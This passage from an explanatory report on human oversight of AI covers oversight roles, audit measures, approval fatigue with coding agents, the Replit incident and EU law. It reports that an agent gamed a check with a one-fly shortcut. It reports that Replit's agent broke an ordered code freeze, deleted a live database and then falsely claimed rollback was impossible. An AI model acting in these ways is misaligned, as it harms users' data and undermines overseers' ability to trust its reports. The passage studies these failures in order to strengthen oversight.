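| Who | The radiologist reporting the scan | Senior radiologists, safety staff, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators |
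| Evidence | The scan, the tool's output, the patient's history | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, near misses, IT faults | Audits, reports of patient harm, negligence claims |
| When | During every scan | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | At set intervals, and after serious incidents |
| Powers | Override the tool, seek a second opinion | Restrict or suspend the tool, have it retrained | Order retraining, restrict use, withdraw certification |

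The radiologist can save the patient whose bleed the tool missed, but she would struggle to notice that the tool works badly on one type of scanner. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital sees 1,000 bleeds a year on its old scanner, of which the tool misses 5%, and 200 on a new scanner, of which it misses 15%. If 20 radiologists share the work equally, each will see an average of 2.5 misses a year from the old scanner and 1.5 from the new one, so the new scanner will seem to each of them to cause less trouble. Only someone who adds up all the cases can see that the tool is three times as likely to miss a bleed on the new scanner. Bias against a group of patients and slow drift can escape individual radiologists in the same way.

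The systemic team can miss other problems too. Suppose the regulator approved the tool for adults, and the hospital starts using it on children. The radiologists may be happy with the outputs, and there may be too few children to change the monthly figures. A compliance officer who compares the tool's actual use with its approved use would find the problem even if no diagnosis had been wrong. A regulator can also connect reports from several hospitals that have each seen only one case.

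However, the slower kinds of oversight depend on the faster one. If radiologists silently ignore the tool's mistakes, the systemic team will have no overrides to count. Monthly meetings and audits also come too late to help the patient currently being scanned.

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, this revealed a possible gap in responsibility between two official overseers. They wrote the cases themselves, so the exercise shows that the template can expose gaps on paper, but it doesn't show whether the template makes patients safer.

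### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS published its checklist in May 2026 so EU institutions could assess their own oversight of automated decisions. It calls for overseers to have the power to halt the process without reprisal, and for job descriptions that explicitly allow them to override the system.

Overriding individual decisions is not always enough. Suppose a reviewer at the insurer notices that the model has rejected five storm claims for the same wrong reason. She can help those five customers by overriding the rejections. But if only half of all wrong rejections reach a reviewer, about five more customers have the same problem and nobody is looking at their files. She can protect them only by stopping the system or persuading someone else to stop it.

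To protect overseers' attention, the EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. It also suggests rotating staff between tasks so that they don't approve everything out of habit, and periodically testing how well they decide without the system. It leaves each institution to set its own workload limit.

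At least two people should independently review any decision with serious consequences. The EDPS's 2025 paper on oversight describes two ways to do this. In a sequential review, a second person checks the first person's decision, which allows time for reflection but may anchor the second person to the first answer. In a parallel review, both decide without knowing the other's view. Reviewers will sometimes disagree with each other, or with a system that reports high confidence, so the checklist includes a written procedure for breaking ties. The insurer would also need to decide what happens to the customer in the meantime. If a wrongful rejection does more harm than a wrongful payment, it could make an interim payment while a manager decides.

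Planted errors help keep overseers alert when real ones are rare. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends similar exercises for automated decisions, provided they do not harm anyone or make overseers perform worse. The insurer would have to remove a planted claim before it triggered a payment or a letter.

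The EDPS also wants institutions to record and analyse every override. This could backfire, because Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after an override may avoid overriding when they cannot easily explain their reasons. Instead, the software could log overrides automatically, and managers could ask for reasons in a random sample of both approvals and overrides. Approving an output would then not always involve less paperwork than overriding it.

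After a failure, the checklist calls for a review that looks for underlying causes instead of a scapegoat. If a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS would have investigators ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage. The institution should then apply what it has learned to its procedures and training, and revisit its oversight procedures whenever it updates the system.

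The power to intervene cannot make up for a bad system, and the EDPS says a system that needs frequent intervention should not be in production. The 2025 paper gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that doctors would catch unsuitable recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them. The EDPS does not define "frequent", so an institution should set its own limit before launch. Otherwise, managers may take a rising number of overrides as proof that their safeguard is working.

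### Does anyone know how to stop it?

A poll by ISACA, an IT professional association, suggests that many organisations could not readily halt an AI system, even if an overseer had the authority to order it. The poll covered more than 3,400 people working in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. According to *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 56% of respondents did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

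In its preview of the results, ISACA (2026) reported that 32% of respondents thought they could halt a system within an hour and 7% thought it would take longer. About 36% said that humans approve most AI actions beforehand, while 20% did not know how people oversee AI decisions. The same share did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown or override process that it tested regularly.

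A poll of awareness cannot show how many organisations lack a way to stop their systems. A privacy specialist may not know about a procedure that the engineers practise every month, and someone who confidently answers "within an hour" may never have tried to stop a system. The percentages also count people, not organisations, and the question about speed concerned security incidents, so the answers are weak evidence about stopping a system that treats customers unfairly. ISACA sells AI training and qualifications, so it has an interest in finding a gap, although that does not make the answers wrong.

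The person who first notices a problem still has to know who has the authority to stop the model. The insurer's model handles 20,000 claims a month, or about 125 per working hour. Suppose a bad update makes it wrongly reject 20% of them. About 25 customers would receive a wrong rejection if staff could stop the model within an hour, but that number would rise to about 600 if they spent three working days finding out who has the authority.

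An organisation can easily measure its ability to intervene, rather than rely on opinions, by holding a timed drill. The drill should include the decision to stop as well as the technical shutdown. It should also continue long enough to show whether staff can do the work without the system, because a stop button is of limited use if people who can process 30 claims an hour then receive 125.

### Measuring whether oversight works

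Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to assess oversight. An auditor can use a checklist, which is cheap but may confirm only that a stop button exists. Researchers can instead observe whether overseers detect bad outputs and intervene correctly. This gives much better evidence, but it takes expertise and money, the results may not apply elsewhere, and nobody knows how often to repeat the test after staff or software change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment if the checklist gives an unclear result.

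The figures that an organisation can collect most easily are also easy to misread:

| A high figure for... | Could be good news | Could be bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Overseers are alert | The system is poor, or overseers distrust a good one |
| Escalations | Staff feel free to raise concerns | Staff lack the authority to settle simple cases |
| Reported near misses | Staff report problems willingly | The system is becoming more dangerous |
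| Agreement with the system | The system is usually right | Overseers approve whatever it produces |

An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS acknowledges that this could reflect justified trust in the tool or a lack of independent judgement. Finding out which would require examining the cases.

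Hospitals have done this for prescribing alerts. Doctors often override them (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*), but ignoring an irrelevant alert can be the right decision. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes a way to judge the quality of overrides. Two people examined patients' records for a sample of 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, and decided whether each override had been clinically justified. A third helped to settle disagreements. The measure is the share of overrides that were justified.

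This measure ignores the errors that nobody overrode. A reviewer who overrides one glaring mistake and approves everything else would score 100%. The insurer should therefore combine it with planted errors, and it will need many of them. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. If she catches 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. The planted errors must also resemble the model's real mistakes, or she will get better at finding errors the model doesn't make.

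An overseer's power to intervene also depends on speed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns the review of AI systems' work at leading AI developers, divides the delay in correcting an action into the time from action to alert, from alert to review, and from review to correction. If the insurer takes nine days to correct a wrong rejection, and the file spends seven of them waiting for a manager's signature, better detection software will not help much.

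A company can also record when people find each defect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes separating defects found during review, after review but before use, and after use. For the insurer, the worst category would be errors discovered only when a customer appeals. But a low number of appeals does not prove that there are few errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences. It also recommends reading individual cases, because a high correction rate does not prove that oversight is good.

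### What oversight costs

Suppose the insurer reviews all 3,000 of its monthly rejections, and each review takes ten minutes. That is 500 hours of work, or about four full-time reviewers if each has 130 hours a month for reading files. A parallel second review of every case would require four more reviewers. Limiting the second review to the largest 10% of claims would add only 50 hours, but a small claim may matter just as much to a customer with little money.

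Delay is harder to plan for. If 150 files arrive each day and the team can finish 140, the queue grows by ten a day. After a month of 20 working days, 200 files are waiting, and a new one will wait more than a day before anyone opens it. Lowering each reviewer's workload limit might improve decisions, but unless the insurer hired more people, the queue would lengthen and customers with valid claims would wait longer. In an emergency department, waiting for a second opinion on every scan could harm more patients than it protected, so it may be better to treat first and have a senior radiologist audit a sample of scans later.

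Sampling saves a lot of work but often misses rare problems. The EDPS gives the example of reviewing 10% of decision records. If a fault affects five customers a month, a random 10% sample will include at least one of them in only about 41% of months, and the auditor must still recognise the error. Reviewing more of the cases that seem risky would help, except with errors that look ordinary.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades or on the system's known weaknesses.

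### How much of this advice has anyone tested?

Very little of this design advice has been properly tested inside an organisation. Sterz and colleagues derived their conditions from philosophy, law, psychology and computer science. The EDPS describes its checklist as an aid to self-assessment, not a formal test of compliance. It also praises Threat Image Projection without giving figures for how much it improves detection. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) note in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that most research on oversight jobs is theoretical, and that the experiments are typically short and laboratory-based.

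Their own study is one of the exceptions. For three months they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable. But they found the work repetitive, disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

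The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' comments before letting them affect students, and the researchers used the comments to change the assistant only once, in week nine. At the same time, they added features to the tutors' software, including a filter for choosing conversations and a page for discussing them with colleagues. Tutors valued both, but understandably remained unsure whether their work mattered. The researchers conclude that a better interface cannot make up for a missing connection between an overseer's intervention and the system's behaviour.

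This suggests that Sterz and colleagues' conditions affect one another, since people who see no effect from their interventions may stop wanting to intervene. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study had eight participants and no comparison group, introduced several changes together, and did not measure whether tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes.

Companies can run stronger tests when they have a commercial reason to. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) describes a trial that measured how merchants' power to override a data-driven tool affected profit at a car-parts retailer. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at Zalando, a large European online retailer, to measure the commercial effect of managers' interventions in its pricing algorithms. A welfare office could test its overseers' powers in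 much the same way, but it would have to count wrongful refusals instead of sales, and some of the people it wrongly refuses will never complain.

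## How does oversight change when AI agents act on their own?

An overseer usually has time to check a score or a recommendation, because nothing happens until somebody uses it. An AI agent turns a goal into a plan and carries it out with software tools, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone reviews them. If the insurer tells an agent to clear a backlog of storm claims, the agent might read the files, ask roofers for quotes, write to customers and change payment records before a reviewer has finished the first file.

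Speed is only part of the difference. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as action. The user sets the goal, but the agent chooses how to reach it. They call the resulting room for error the "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can misread the goal, form a bad plan for the right goal, or carry out a good plan badly. Someone who sees only the finished work may be unable to tell which of these happened, or that anything went wrong.

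### A right answer from the wrong method

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly, then average those figures across the group.

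The agent produced a tidy file with figures within the scientists' margin of error, so it passed. When the team later reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent all the others, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Passi and Singh quote the verdict that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Suppose five flies have average speeds of 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 millimetres a second. The group average is 10, and an agent that used only the third fly would also get 10. If it used only the first fly in the next experiment, it would get 4. A reviewer who compared the first answer with the truth would find no error, so a hit rate that counts only wrong outputs doesn't include this kind of failure.

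The episode comes from one laboratory where staff were testing agents, and Passi and Singh do not estimate how often such shortcuts occur. Staff in a busy office would be less likely to look for them.

### Before, during and after the work

According to Passi and Singh, effective oversight of an agent requires that users know what it can and cannot do, observe its actions, control its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is little help to someone who cannot tell when to press it. In the products they examined, developers mostly provided some control and ways to intervene, such as confirmation prompts, which are easier to build than a readable account of what the agent has done.

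People can oversee an agent at three times:

| Practice | When | What the overseer does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Before the work | Sets limits and permissions, gives guidance, revises the plan | She has to foresee the failure |
| Monitoring | During the work | Looks for warning signs, approves steps, stops the agent | The agent acts faster than she can read |
| Auditing | Afterwards | Reconstructs the steps from the records | Harm may already have happened |

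The laboratory had trouble steering the agent. A short prompt left the agent to work out the method, while a long one already contained much of the scientific work. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long prompt cost more to run.

To monitor the work, the lead researcher relied on a simple graph of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the lines on the graph did not alternate, he knew something had gone wrong earlier. But the graph could not reveal every error. One programming language used there counts from zero and another counts from one. If an agent moved data between them without adjusting for this, it could attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looked plausible.

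Auditing caught the substituted fly, but reading an agent's records can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh describe a test in which researchers asked a team of five agents which two birthplaces of US presidents were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which an auditor reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read. That may be worthwhile for a scientific result that nobody has published yet, but it is too late to stop a payment that has already left the bank.

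### Approval fatigue

Developers often try to solve the timing problem by making the agent ask permission before it acts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found these permission prompts in 15 production systems, making them one of the two most widely used kinds of control in industry. The prompts can lead to approval fatigue, where users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

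Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user of an agent wants to finish her own work but must also judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe. Every careful check delays the work she was using the agent to speed up. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one of the 18 practitioners interviewed complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

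Users approve nearly all permission prompts in Claude Code. Salerno and colleagues cite a rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. As with the Spanish police officers who nearly always followed VioGén, these rates do not prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that people examine a whole plan more closely than a single command. Plans also give them more to disagree with, though, including matters of taste.

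In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through. This is striking evidence against relying on prompts, but Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers were also working in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and people protecting their employer's live systems might do better.

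Developers describe their own habits more favourably. Of the 107 who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge an agent's action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make the effect on the files clear. For example, a prompt may show a short command that starts a script without showing what the script will do. Because the paper examined only reported problems, it cannot measure how often approval works.

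Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about control rooms and add that the damage could also affect the agent. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, training may favour confident summaries that tired people accept quickly. This is plausible, but their position paper does not measure the effect. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test is consistent with fatigue within a session, but it does not show whether there is a lasting loss of skill.

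They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. There is some evidence of adaptation, however. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may have replaced a check that was not working with one that suits them better, although the data do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

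### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He was "vibe coding", which means describing software in ordinary language and leaving an AI system to write it. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which according to SaaStr held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

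Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change anything, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still ran destructive commands after some of its database queries came back empty. It then told him he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. This was false, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself.

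When he asked for an explanation, the agent's reply included an apology for having "panicked". Passi and Singh note that agents' accounts of their own actions are often incomplete or wrong, so the apology is poor evidence of the cause.

The agent broke the freeze and gave false information about recovery. Several features of the setup determined how much damage these errors could do. The app used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent could change it. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's product had no way to enforce one. Lemkin also had no mode for discussing plans with the agent without risking changes. The agent could not access Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain its false answer.

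The counterfactual test gives a fairly clear result:

| If this had been different | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent had obeyed the freeze | No deletion |
| The software had enforced the freeze | The agent's command would have failed |
| Test and live data had been separate | The agent would have deleted only test data |
| Lemkin had known that rollback worked | The same deletion, but a faster recovery |
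| No backup had existed | Permanent loss |

Both diagnoses are right, but one problem could be fixed sooner than the other. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a statement that NDTV reproduced, and said the company had begun separating test and live databases over the weekend. No developer could promise that quickly that its agent would always follow instructions. Separate databases would also have limited the damage from many other mistakes, including ones nobody had thought of. Replit's later documentation describes a separate live database that opens in read-only mode in its database tool.

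The customer, SaaStr, was partly responsible. It had put real records into an app that was still being built and had assumed, without checking, that the test database was separate. The Stack suggested that Lemkin should have read the instructions before believing the agent about rollback. Lemkin told Fortune he would now challenge such an answer. Still, a product for non-programmers should not depend on users knowing how its databases work.

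### Sorting the causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a framework for investigating incidents like this one. It sorts causes into system factors, which come from how developers train and build the agent, contextual factors, which come from the task and its setting, and "cognitive errors", which are visible flaws in how the agent handled information or acted. The term does not imply a human-like mind. Ezell and colleagues did not analyse the Replit case, but the known facts would fit their categories roughly like this:

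| Category | What it covers | In the Replit case |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, learning methods, standing instructions, and the code connecting the model to its tools | No code to block changes during a freeze |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | Power to change live data, no access to the backup documentation |
| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making and execution | Acting against the freeze, drawing a false conclusion about recovery |

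Some causes could go in more than one row. For example, the shared database was part of the agent's setting, but Replit had designed it. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise investigators to choose the category that best helps them find a remedy.

The framework prevents an investigator from stopping at the agent's disobedience, which is the most visible cause and the hardest to fix. Ezell and colleagues describe an aviation method with separate levels for unsafe supervision and organisational influences, but their own detailed list of factors has no equivalent. An investigator could therefore follow the list closely without asking who at SaaStr decided to use real data, or whether anyone had tested the backups.

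To confirm any of these causes, an investigator would need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and any recent changes, and details of the tools it used. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep these records and make them available on request. The public account of the deletion comes mainly from Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, so the rows on training and decision-making are the least certain.

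### Public bodies that approve a system once

Large organisations often have more oversight than a founder working alone, but it may come at the wrong time. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) is based on interviews with six officials from six German agencies, three federal, two state and one municipal. Separate units typically handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and could veto a project. Project teams consulted these units at specific points, such as when a project started or began using a new kind of data. The officials did not generally treat oversight as a continuing task after approval.

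Those units have authority that many overseers lack. But if a benefits office deploys an agent that chooses different steps for each case, a data protection officer who approved it in March cannot know which records it combines in June. If she had to approve each step, that would fill her working day. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the oversight must move to the departments that use the agent, with some central coordination.

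One obstacle to this in their interviews was that staff outside the digital units often had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw supervising imperfect tools as another burden. Moving oversight to them without giving them more time would recreate the double role that worries Mitchell and colleagues. Some officials described a more promising arrangement, in which compliance experts sat on a project's steering team from the start, and said it made projects more successful.

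The sample is only six officials, all from a course on AI that the first author coordinated. They described how their agencies oversee existing digital projects. The conclusions about agents are the researchers' inference.

### Limits and undo in place of constant approval

The Replit case supports a proposal to restrict what an agent can reach and make its actions reversible, so that people approve only actions that cross a boundary rather than every action. Many developers already follow this in part. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and some interviewees relied on backups.

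Suppose the insurer's agent takes 500 actions a day and a reviewer has one hour to check them, or about seven seconds for each. If 480 of the actions are drafts or changes that the insurer can easily undo, she can skip those and spend three minutes on each of the other 20, such as payments and letters to customers. She may still approve them out of habit, but she has time to open the file.

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) seems to count against the proposal. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the cases an AI model referred to them. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never"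 for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| | Decided every action | AI model referred cases | Wrote rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection, mainly because they rarely used the rules to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions referred to them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval. The second group's results also suggest that better detection may not be enough, because the model referred all seven unrequested actions to every participant, and they approved nearly half.

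Yan's participants had nothing at stake, and a real user might have welcomed some of the unrequested actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added extra people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. Most importantly, the experiment tested limits that users wrote for themselves in a few minutes. A company could instead decide that no agent may alter its live database, and its employees would then not be asked to approve such changes. The results are therefore weak evidence against having limits, though they do give a good reason not to leave those decisions to each user.

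Firm limits also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolated environments as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. If the limits are too tight, staff will ask for exceptions until the limits restrict very little. An automated check takes less work and interrupts people less, but the one in Anthropic's test missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

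Reversibility has a different weakness, because not every action can be undone. The insurer can restore a database, but it cannot unsend a letter containing a customer's medical details, and it may never recover a payment to a fraudster. It can make some of these actions reversible for a while, for instance by holding payments for 24 hours, but honest customers then have to wait. Somebody also has to notice that an action was wrong before it can be undone. The laboratory could have rerun its fly analysis at any time, but it had no reason to until someone read the agent's steps. An organisation that replaces approvals with backups therefore needs to use some of the time it saves for auditing, and to test the backups without relying on the agent's reports about them.

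The proposal also moves the important decision from the user, who often answers constant prompts badly and in a hurry, to whoever sets the agent's permissions, perhaps months earlier. Passi and Singh advise deployers to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access or require it to repeat a task. If nobody in the organisation has that job, the agent will run with the default access its developer chose, as Replit's did at SaaStr.

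## What do laws and standards require of organisations?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, probably has the most detailed rules on human oversight of any AI law. Langer and colleagues note that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements.

The EU's oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI for choosing job applicants, marking exams, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets welfare benefits, as well as AI that performs a safety function in some regulated products. The rules probably wouldn't cover the insurer's storm-claims model, because the only insurance uses on the high-risk list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover.

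### Developers enable oversight, deployers staff it

The Act divides the work of oversight between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. Under Article 14, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its outputs. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, reject an output and stop the system safely. The developer can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

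Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that deployers control many of the conditions that make oversight effective, such as how much time reviewers have and how managers measure their productivity.

Suppose an employer buys a hiring tool that explains each rejection and lets a recruiter reverse it, then gives one recruiter four hours to check 400 rejections, or 36 seconds each. The developer may have met its duty, but the employer could well be breaking Article 26. The Act sets no minimum time, however, so a regulator would have to argue that 36 seconds is not the necessary support Article 26 requires. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources.

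The Act specifies a number of overseers only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. At least two competent people with the necessary authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if the law treats it as disproportionate there.

### Duties before and after launch

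Article 9 requires the developer to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test it against measures and thresholds set beforehand. A team therefore could not wait until it had seen its test results to decide that wrongly rejecting 2% of applicants is acceptable. The article does not specify who in the company sets the threshold or who can refuse the launch.

Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after launch. The deployer must monitor the system too. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the developer and the regulator and suspend use.

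The deployer must also tell the developer immediately about any serious incident. Under Article 73, the developer normally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident to report it to the regulator. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights also count as serious incidents, so a developer could have to report that its hiring tool illegally rejected older applicants.

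The developer must then investigate. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes until it has told the authorities. These investigations could eventually supply the evidence about causes that news reports lack. However, developers send their reports to regulators, and Article 73 does not require anyone to publish them.

### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

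| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank could therefore launch a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and use it for years without having to meet the Act's oversight duties. It would also have a reason to put off redesigning the model, even if drift had made it less accurate.

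The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 9, 14, 26 or 73, but it made several changes around them:

- **Products.** The European Commission can limit some of the developer's duties, including those on human oversight, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify the products and duties by 2 August 2027. The deployer's duties in Article 26 are not among those it can limit.
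- **Machinery.** Articles 14 and 26 will no longer apply directly to AI safety components in machinery. The EU's machinery law will cover them instead.
- **Training.** The Act originally told organisations to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to support the development of that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent.
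- **Guidance.** The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems must now cover Article 26.

The guidelines could matter most to overseers. If they explained what "authority" and "support" mean in practice, the recruiter with 36 seconds per file would have a much stronger case.

### When does a human decision count?

Data protection law covers automated decisions whether or not the software is AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view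 and contest the decision.

This rule covers some systems that the AI Act does not. It would probably apply to the insurer's automatic rejections and to a European version of Robodebt, whose fixed formula probably would not count as AI under the Act.

A company may still be subject to Article 22 even if an employee confirms every result. According to DLA Piper, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has consistently stressed that the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

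In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score, but it gave her only general information and argued that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could refuse to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it because it had never seen the calculation.

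A lender's records are the obvious evidence of whether its staff really decide who gets a loan. If 1,000 applicants scored below a bank's cut-off and staff refused 990 of them, the bank would have trouble arguing that its staff made the real decision. If staff refused 800 instead, and the files on the other 200 showed what had changed their minds, the human decision would look genuine. The Court did not set a percentage, and 990 refusals could also mean that the score is very accurate.

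If human involvement is judged by how often staff depart from a score, a company can make its staff look independent by encouraging them to override the score more often. The experiments on human review suggest that this will usually make decisions worse if the score is more accurate than the staff. A better sign of human involvement is whether staff looked at relevant evidence that the score left out and were free to act on it.

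The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a similar test. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person. Ministers can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

The same Act relaxed the rules on solely automated decisions. The GDPR forbids them with a few exceptions, while UK law now generally permits them if the organisation informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A British company therefore has a statutory test for human involvement but less reason to involve a human before the decision. Customers usually have to ask for human intervention afterwards, and many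 never will.

### Do voluntary frameworks name who decides?

Organisations can also follow voluntary frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and assigns roles. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and tracks those risks. Under Manage, it decides what to do about them, including whether to use the system at all.

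ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 that has since become a European one, sets requirements for an AI management system. Such a system consists of the policies, roles, reviews and records that an organisation uses to run its AI work. The standard suits organisations of any size that provide or use AI, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it.

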